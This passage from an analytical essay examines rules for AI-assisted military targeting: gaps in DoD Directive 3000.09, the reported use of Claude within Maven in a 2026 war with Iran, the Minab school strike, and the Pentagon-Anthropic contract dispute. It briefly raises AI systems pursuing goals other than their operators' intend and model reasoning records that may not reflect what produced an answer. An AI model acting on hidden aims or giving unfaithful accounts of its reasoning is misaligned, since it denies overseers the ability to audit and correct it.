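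Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that researchers have observed all these technical failures "in experimental settings" and that the failures "could plausibly" affect military operations. They give no example from a war, but this is hard to interpret because an army that found its targeting data corrupted would have good reason to keep it secret. The findings justify testing decision-support systems for these faults, but they cannot show how often the faults occur in the field.

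The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, in autonomous weapons. Anthropic's Claude is reportedly used within Palantir's Maven Smart System, which is decision-support software. If the failures seen in the laboratory occur in war, they may well occur first in software that the Directive does not cover.

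The memo also warns that users may trust the system too much, accept the advice that fits what they already believe, or let it do their reasoning for them. Over time they may lose the skill to assess targets without it. There is some evidence of excessive trust from operations, chiefly the testimony about Lavender, which the Israeli military disputes. The loss of skill is a forecast, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways write only that repeated deference "may erode" an operator's abilities.

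### Why separate software escapes

The Directive comes close to covering these systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy for identifying potential targets, "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets", as long as the operator controls which targets to engage. Gospel does much of this, according to the Israeli military. If a drone's onboard computer picks out vehicles and shows them to its operator, the department must test that function and have lawyers review the weapon. But the Directive does not apply to a similar program that runs on a server at headquarters and sends its list to pilots, because the server is not part of a weapon system.

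The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* explicitly excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems". This is a seventh exclusion, added to the six in the 2012 version, which included mines and unguided munitions. The addition may have changed little, since the earlier version also applied only to weapon systems, but it makes it harder to argue that the current text covers a program such as Gospel.

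The exclusion is consistent with the Directive's purpose of reducing weapon failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", since a list of targets cannot fire at anything. A program that serves aircraft, artillery and special forces also belongs to no single weapon, so no weapon's test programme would naturally include it. But the location of the software makes no difference to the people under attack. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

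Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to amend the Directive to include guidelines on human oversight of decision-support systems. They make four demands:

- a named person in the chain of command is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force;
- operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle;
- the department keeps logs and readable records of the system's reasoning, so that investigators can audit its output;
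- lawyers review every such system as a "means or method of warfare".

Reclassifying the software as a semi-autonomous weapon would achieve much of what they want on auditing and legal review, because the Directive already has rules on both. But the software would not need senior approval, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that requirement.

The memo's proposals for a named person and repeated review go beyond what the Directive requires of any weapon. A person would have to examine every target that a program suggests, while an approved autonomous weapon could still attack targets that nobody had examined. There are reasons to treat the two differently, since the weapon has passed a senior review and must keep to a set time and area, whereas a targeting program may supply targets for a whole campaign. Still, a department might shift more target selection into the weapon itself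 to avoid the extra work. Anyone adding the memo's rules to the Directive would have to deal with that incentive.

Auditable records would reliably show investigators what a commander saw, but would be less reliable on why the software recommended it. A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but that reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. The memo partly acknowledges this limit in a separate recommendation on procurement, where Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon require "faithful" reasoning records and make suppliers declare any limits on how far people can interpret their systems.

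Outside the Directive, the rules for this software are weaker or not yet in place. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to develop a common method of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that "major" means at least 500 users a year, so a powerful tool used by a small targeting staff could escape assessment. The department also has six tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report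 shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, but the survey still supports Rosen's view that informal policy is a poor substitute for firm requirements.

### Can people review every target?

Simple arithmetic suggests that careful review at each stage is possible even in a fast war. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If each target had received three ten-minute reviews, when analysts proposed it, when planners chose a weapon and just before the strike, the reviews would have taken 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. If reviewers also had to examine two rejected candidates for every target struck, the work would require about 190 people. The US military could find that many people, and it could review many of the targets before a war began.

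Targets that appear suddenly are a harder problem. When a missile launcher is about to drive away, there may be only ten minutes to decide. ARI observes that automation is most valuable when decisions are fast and numerous, which is also when human oversight works worst. The memo does not define a careful review or make an exception for emergencies.

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. The rule is clear and would suit fast combat. But five seconds is a quarter of the time that Israeli officers reportedly spent on each name from Lavender, the sort of approval Rosen considers perfunctory. A single minimum short enough for every battle will be too short to protect a family whose house is on a target list. A workable rule would probably need different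 minimums, with far more time for a planned attack on a home than for one on a moving launcher. The Directive already makes a similar distinction by exempting some defences against sudden attack from senior review.

### The case for a narrower update

Tan thinks the Directive needs clearer definitions rather than a "wholesale overhaul". His main example concerns the term "specific target group". A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one as semi-autonomous weapons, or whether the group the operator selected no longer exists. If the swarm's attack then violates the law of armed conflict, it is also unclear how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

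Tan also wants the Pentagon to say how it classifies "agentic" systems, meaning AI that can plan and carry out tasks in several steps, including proposing courses of action to commanders. He and Rosen see the same gap here, but his remedy would not necessarily close it. The Pentagon could simply state that such software is not a weapon system, and the people who use it would then have no new duties. His proposal is better suited to a 90-day rewrite and would settle real questions about drones, but it would do little about hurried approval unless the department also attached requirements to the new categories.

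Blanchard and Bruun, writing about international rules, conclude that governments could reasonably add decision-support systems to existing talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process, or take no specific approach. The two technologies share problems of reliability and oversight, and they can be hard to tell apart in practice. But people relying too heavily on a system's advice is a different legal problem from a weapon whose effects its user cannot foresee. For the Pentagon, this reasoning would support either extending the Directive or writing a separate one for decision support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways do not explain why they prefer to amend the existing Directive, though amending a familiar policy that officials are already rewriting is likely to be quicker.

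Horowitz is less worried about the Directive. He told NOTUS that his team had written the current version so that it could adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He saw more need for Congress to legislate the human role in decisions about force. The Senate's defence bill, which had not reached the floor in June, would do this in part by prohibiting the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That rule would apply to planning software as well as weapons, and a later administration could not drop it by rewriting a directive. But the phrase comes from the Directive, and the bill does not define what the judgment must involve.

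## Whether voluntary rules restrain AI-assisted targeting

Rosen made her fullest case for voluntary rules in her August 2024 article on military AI governance, where she argued that progress would come more from policy than from new law. By policy she meant rules of engagement, codes of conduct and guidance that governments write for their own forces, as well as declarations between states. Since then, the United States has fought a war with Iran in which AI helped choose targets, and has tried to expel a supplier that limited how the military could use its AI model.

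### The argument for policy over treaties

Rosen's first premise is that existing law applies to AI. She called AI a tool, and a commander who uses it owes civilians the same duties as one who doesn't. The United States, Britain and Russia have all said that international humanitarian law is enough to regulate autonomous weapons, and Rosen judged this view "largely correct". Later in the same article she called it a "pernicious myth" that existing law is enough across the full range of military AI. The two statements are compatible if the first is about attacks and the second is about everything that leads up to them. A program that sifts phone records for an intelligence agency doesn't carry out attacks, and the law on attacks has few rules about how to build or test it.

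Her second premise is that a treaty or ban is unlikely, because states have debated one on autonomous weapons for more than a decade with little progress. This premise gained support in December 2025, when the United States voted against even a non-binding UN resolution on military AI. But the same administration had let the Declaration's working groups lapse, so the political climate that makes a treaty unlikely has also damaged her alternative.

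She then argued that the law has gaps and that outsiders can rarely verify compliance with it. She reasoned that policy can fill the gaps faster and build agreement on norms among states that would not sign a treaty. She called this "the most viable path" in the geopolitical climate of the time. Her argument concerns what states will accept and does not establish how much an accepted policy restrains them.

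### The verification problem

Inspectors cannot easily tell whether software helped to select a target, because AI need not change how a weapon looks, and many weapons can switch between modes with and without it. Decision-support software is even harder to detect, because a bomb leaves the same crater whether a program or an analyst proposed the target. Rosen concluded that cheating would be much easier than under conventional arms control, where inspectors can count missile silos.

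If nobody outside an army can tell whether it broke a treaty on AI targeting, nobody outside can tell whether it broke a voluntary commitment either. But joining a voluntary commitment is less risky, because a government that suspects a rival of cheating can leave overnight. The ease of leaving helps explain why more than 50 states have endorsed the Declaration, and it is also why their endorsement restrains them so little.

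A better defence of Rosen's position is that many of the Declaration's measures work through an army's own trainers, engineers and lawyers, who can see what foreign inspectors can't. This could change behaviour in an army that wants to comply. But a treaty could use the same people by requiring each party to write the measures into national law. States have also often made binding rules they could not verify. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and neither does most of the humanitarian law Rosen relies on. The difficulty of verification helps explain why states resist a treaty on military AI, but it does not show that a treaty would restrain them less than a declaration.

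### Who has to conduct legal reviews

The existing duties are uneven. For example, Article 36, the treaty rule on legal reviews, binds only parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it. China and Russia are parties, so on paper the treaty requires them, but not the United States or Israel, to review new weapons.

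American lawyers review weapons anyway, because Pentagon policy requires it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for mandatory reviews of decision-support systems as a "means or method of warfare". That phrase comes from the treaty, but the duty they propose would come from the Directive, so a later defence secretary could remove it. The proposal also goes further than Rosen did in 2024, when she wrote only that Article 36 would not necessarily cover such software.

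The duties that apply during an attack depend less on treaty membership. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target and limit harm to civilians, and the International Committee of the Red Cross lists these duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) uses them to answer the argument that fast wars leave no time for checks. What is feasible depends on circumstances, but an army should not be able to create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. If a commander chooses software because it speeds up attacks, he is responsible for the resulting lack of time for checks. If states accept this interpretation, it would close part of the gap that worries Rosen without any new rule.

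### One strike, three users

In their memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a strike on vehicles near a town. When the vehicles prepare to leave, the software switches to a bomb with a larger blast radius. Suppose its estimate of civilian deaths rises from two to eight, and both figures rely on a population map made before refugees arrived. The second estimate repeats the first one's error of leaving out the refugees, even though it looks like a fresh check.

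If the US military runs the software, the Declaration calls for testing, legal safeguards, senior oversight before deployment, and training that would teach the analyst to distrust the map. It doesn't require anyone to look at the map again when the plan changes. It's also unclear how much weight American officials still give the Declaration, since they stopped its process in 2025. The Directive may cover the bomb, but not the separate program that selected it. The law of war still requires the commander to take feasible precautions, and in this example it is the only one of the three that clearly applies to his decision when he makes it.

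If the CIA runs the strike, the Directive does not apply, and the Declaration may not either, since its first measure refers to military organisations. If the agency instead passes the target to the Air Force, the pilots' commander would have a duty to verify a recommendation whose sources the agency might refuse to show him. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires intelligence agencies to test their AI, but an agency can do so and still rely on an old map. Rosen argues that outside an armed conflict, the stricter standards of human rights law should govern the strike.

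A state that has not endorsed the Declaration, such as Israel, has no obligations under either document. It has the same duties under customary international law as other states, and whatever procedures it sets for itself. The two American documents would affect how an army prepares for this strike much more than the ten minutes in which someone decides on it.

### Claude and Maven in the war with Iran

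The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, using software that does much of what the memo describes. The data analytics company Palantir makes the software, called the Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's Claude and combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the Washington Post and the Guardian, reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The system also reportedly recommended weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

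Some later accounts describe all of the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day as Claude's suggestions, but the original reports attribute hundreds to the system. Nobody has published how many of the targets it proposed first, how many of them planners had chosen before the war, or how many of its suggestions officers rejected. The military confirmed to Fox News that it used advanced AI tools and said humans made the final decisions. Rosen would accept that account and ask what the humans could check.

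The savings in labour suggest why checking is difficult. A Georgetown University study of an earlier use of Maven, cited by The Decoder, found that an artillery unit of 20 people could do the work of 2,000 staff. If an army keeps only those 20, it loses most of the people who might have noticed a mistake. It could reassign some of the rest to review, as Rosen has urged, but the study does not indicate that armies do so. Maven's errors are another reason to want reviewers. In 2024 its algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in snow, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). Those figures predate the Iran war and may understate the current system's accuracy.

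### What investigators have found about Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths. By mid-March, Human Rights Watch (2026) had cited a New York Times report on preliminary US findings that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data. The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base.

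In September, CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, said that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and excessive reliance on AI for the strike on an Iranian primary school. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

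None of this establishes that AI caused the strike. An outdated database entry could have misled planners even without AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. In late October, however, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and AI's role was unresolved.

If the September reports are right, some officers trusted the software to do a check that its maker says it was never meant to do. The Declaration, which the United States wrote, includes a measure on training meant to prevent that kind of mistake. This would show that the leading sponsor of a norm can fail to convey it to the people who need it, but not that the norm has no effect, since training may have prevented other mistakes that nobody heard about.

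Minab also supports Rosen's point about verification. The monitoring group Airwars could document the names and ages of the dead, and journalists could reconstruct the attack, but almost everything the public knows about Maven's part in it came from officials talking to reporters.

### The clash over "any lawful use"

While preparing for this war, the military was also in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had begun using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a $200 million contract and accepted restrictions on how it could use the model. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum changed the terms by giving the department 180 days to put an "any lawful use" clause into its contracts. Rosen quotes the memorandum's reasoning that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a system pursues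 something other than what its operators intend.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 27 February Hegseth publicly ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on 28 February the bombing began, with Claude still in use. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, had denied any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, according to a Fox News report carried by WFMD. The dispute was therefore partly about who should have the power to set limits, and less about any use the Pentagon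 said it planned.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in late August that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that she found the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with Anthropic hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

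On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The litigation concerns free speech, fair procedure and procurement law, so whatever the court decides, it will not settle how carefully an officer must review a target that Claude has ranked.

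### Contracts and statutes

Rosen wrote about the dispute in March, before any of these rulings. She thought the designation was unjustified on the public evidence, since the Pentagon could have ended the contract or invited new bids instead. But she also thought that companies such as Anthropic had stepped in because public rules were missing, and that their contracts are "not a substitute for governance frameworks".

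Rosen's example was the Pentagon's deal with OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor. OpenAI accepted the clause on lawful purposes and reportedly negotiated safeguards, including a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons and a place for its own security-cleared engineers inside the Pentagon. The two sides wrote these terms quickly and in private, without Congress, and did not publish the contract. A government that dislikes one company's limits can also turn to another.

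The dispute supports Rosen's argument more strongly than she claimed. Neither of Anthropic's prohibitions covered decision support. Claude could rank targets without violating either one as long as a person approved each strike, and it reportedly did so in Iran. Even if Anthropic won the dispute completely, AI-assisted targeting would not change.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, agrees with Rosen that a supplier should not govern military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". This worry is reasonable, since a commander needs to know before a battle whether the software will work. But an "any lawful use" clause leaves the law as the only limit, and Rosen argues that the law has gaps.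 She warned that the United States was deploying frontier AI in war without the "statutory frameworks" that the stakes require.

Her 2026 position seems very different from her position in 2024, when she wrote that the future of military AI governance depended on policy efforts "rather than legal regulation". But her view of treaties has not changed, and her support for a statute builds on it. An American statute does not need Russia's agreement, and it largely avoids the verification problem because Congress can demand records that a foreign inspector would never see.

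Her position on domestic law has changed more. In 2024 she presented policy guidance as the main way to fill legal gaps, but in March 2026 she counted the Directive's status as mere policy as a weakness. She probably changed her view because she had seen an administration replace the policies she was relying on. The change is not complete, because in a memo she co-wrote that spring she again asked the Pentagon to amend the Directive. She may see an amended directive as a quick fix while Congress works on a statute, but she has not said which protections need a statute and which can safely remain policy.

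### Binding limits

Human Rights Watch wants governments to go much further. In June 2026 it called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states had guarantees of reliable data, traceable outputs and human control at a speed people can manage. It also criticised the Declaration and the REAIM summits for their language of "responsibility", which it thinks obscures states' existing duties. Rosen made a milder version of this criticism in 2024, warning that "responsible AI" leaves too much room for interpretation.

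A moratorium would deal directly with the hurried approvals that neither American document prevents. Its weak point is the phrase "the basis". If the phrase means the sole basis, armies will say they already comply, because an officer consults other intelligence before approving. If it covers any target that software first suggested, the moratorium would remove tools that armies now consider essential, and Rosen's doubts about whether states would accept a treaty would apply more strongly. It would also stop uses that might protect civilians, such as software that compares a target list with recent satellite images. A working check of that kind could have helped at Minab.

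Congress has less ambitious options. The Senate's 2026 defence bill includes a standard of human judgment but does not define it. The Brennan Center proposes requiring tests, before and during use, of any AI that puts civilians' lives at risk. That rule would cover decision support wherever the software runs. The Brennan Center also notes that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its testing and ended most of its work on protecting civilians. A new rule would not solve that problem by itself, and without those people a statute would be little better than a directive.

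Some pressure on Congress is coming from its own hearings. Witnesses told a hearing in September that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Rosen had been making a similar argument since the war in Gaza.

### The fear of helping adversaries

Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, raised the opposite concern with Rosen and others at a conference. He argued that AI will shift the balance of power, and that in some cases the most responsible course may be not to regulate beyond what the law already requires. In her 2024 article, Rosen repeated his question of whether a state should bind itself to stricter standards if AI gives its enemies a decisive advantage. She did not answer it, but took it as a reason not to treat "responsible AI" as the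 only test of good policy.

His question is harder to dismiss because a government that slows its own targeting cannot confirm that its rival has done the same. In its strategy memorandum, the Pentagon starts from a similar fear about China and reaches a broader conclusion, that it should accept imperfect systems for the sake of speed.

The argument is stronger for some targets than for others. Against an equally strong enemy with hundreds of mobile launchers, a mandatory ten-minute review could lead to deaths on one's own side, so Payne's question is a serious one. It is much less serious for a fixed building on a list drawn up for the first day of a war whose starting date the attacker chooses. Checking such a target against recent images gives the enemy no advantage and saves a missile for something that matters. Many of the reforms Rosen wants, such as testing, audit trails and training,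 also take place before any battle. They cost money and delay new software, which the Pentagon takes seriously, but they need not slow a commander once the fighting starts.
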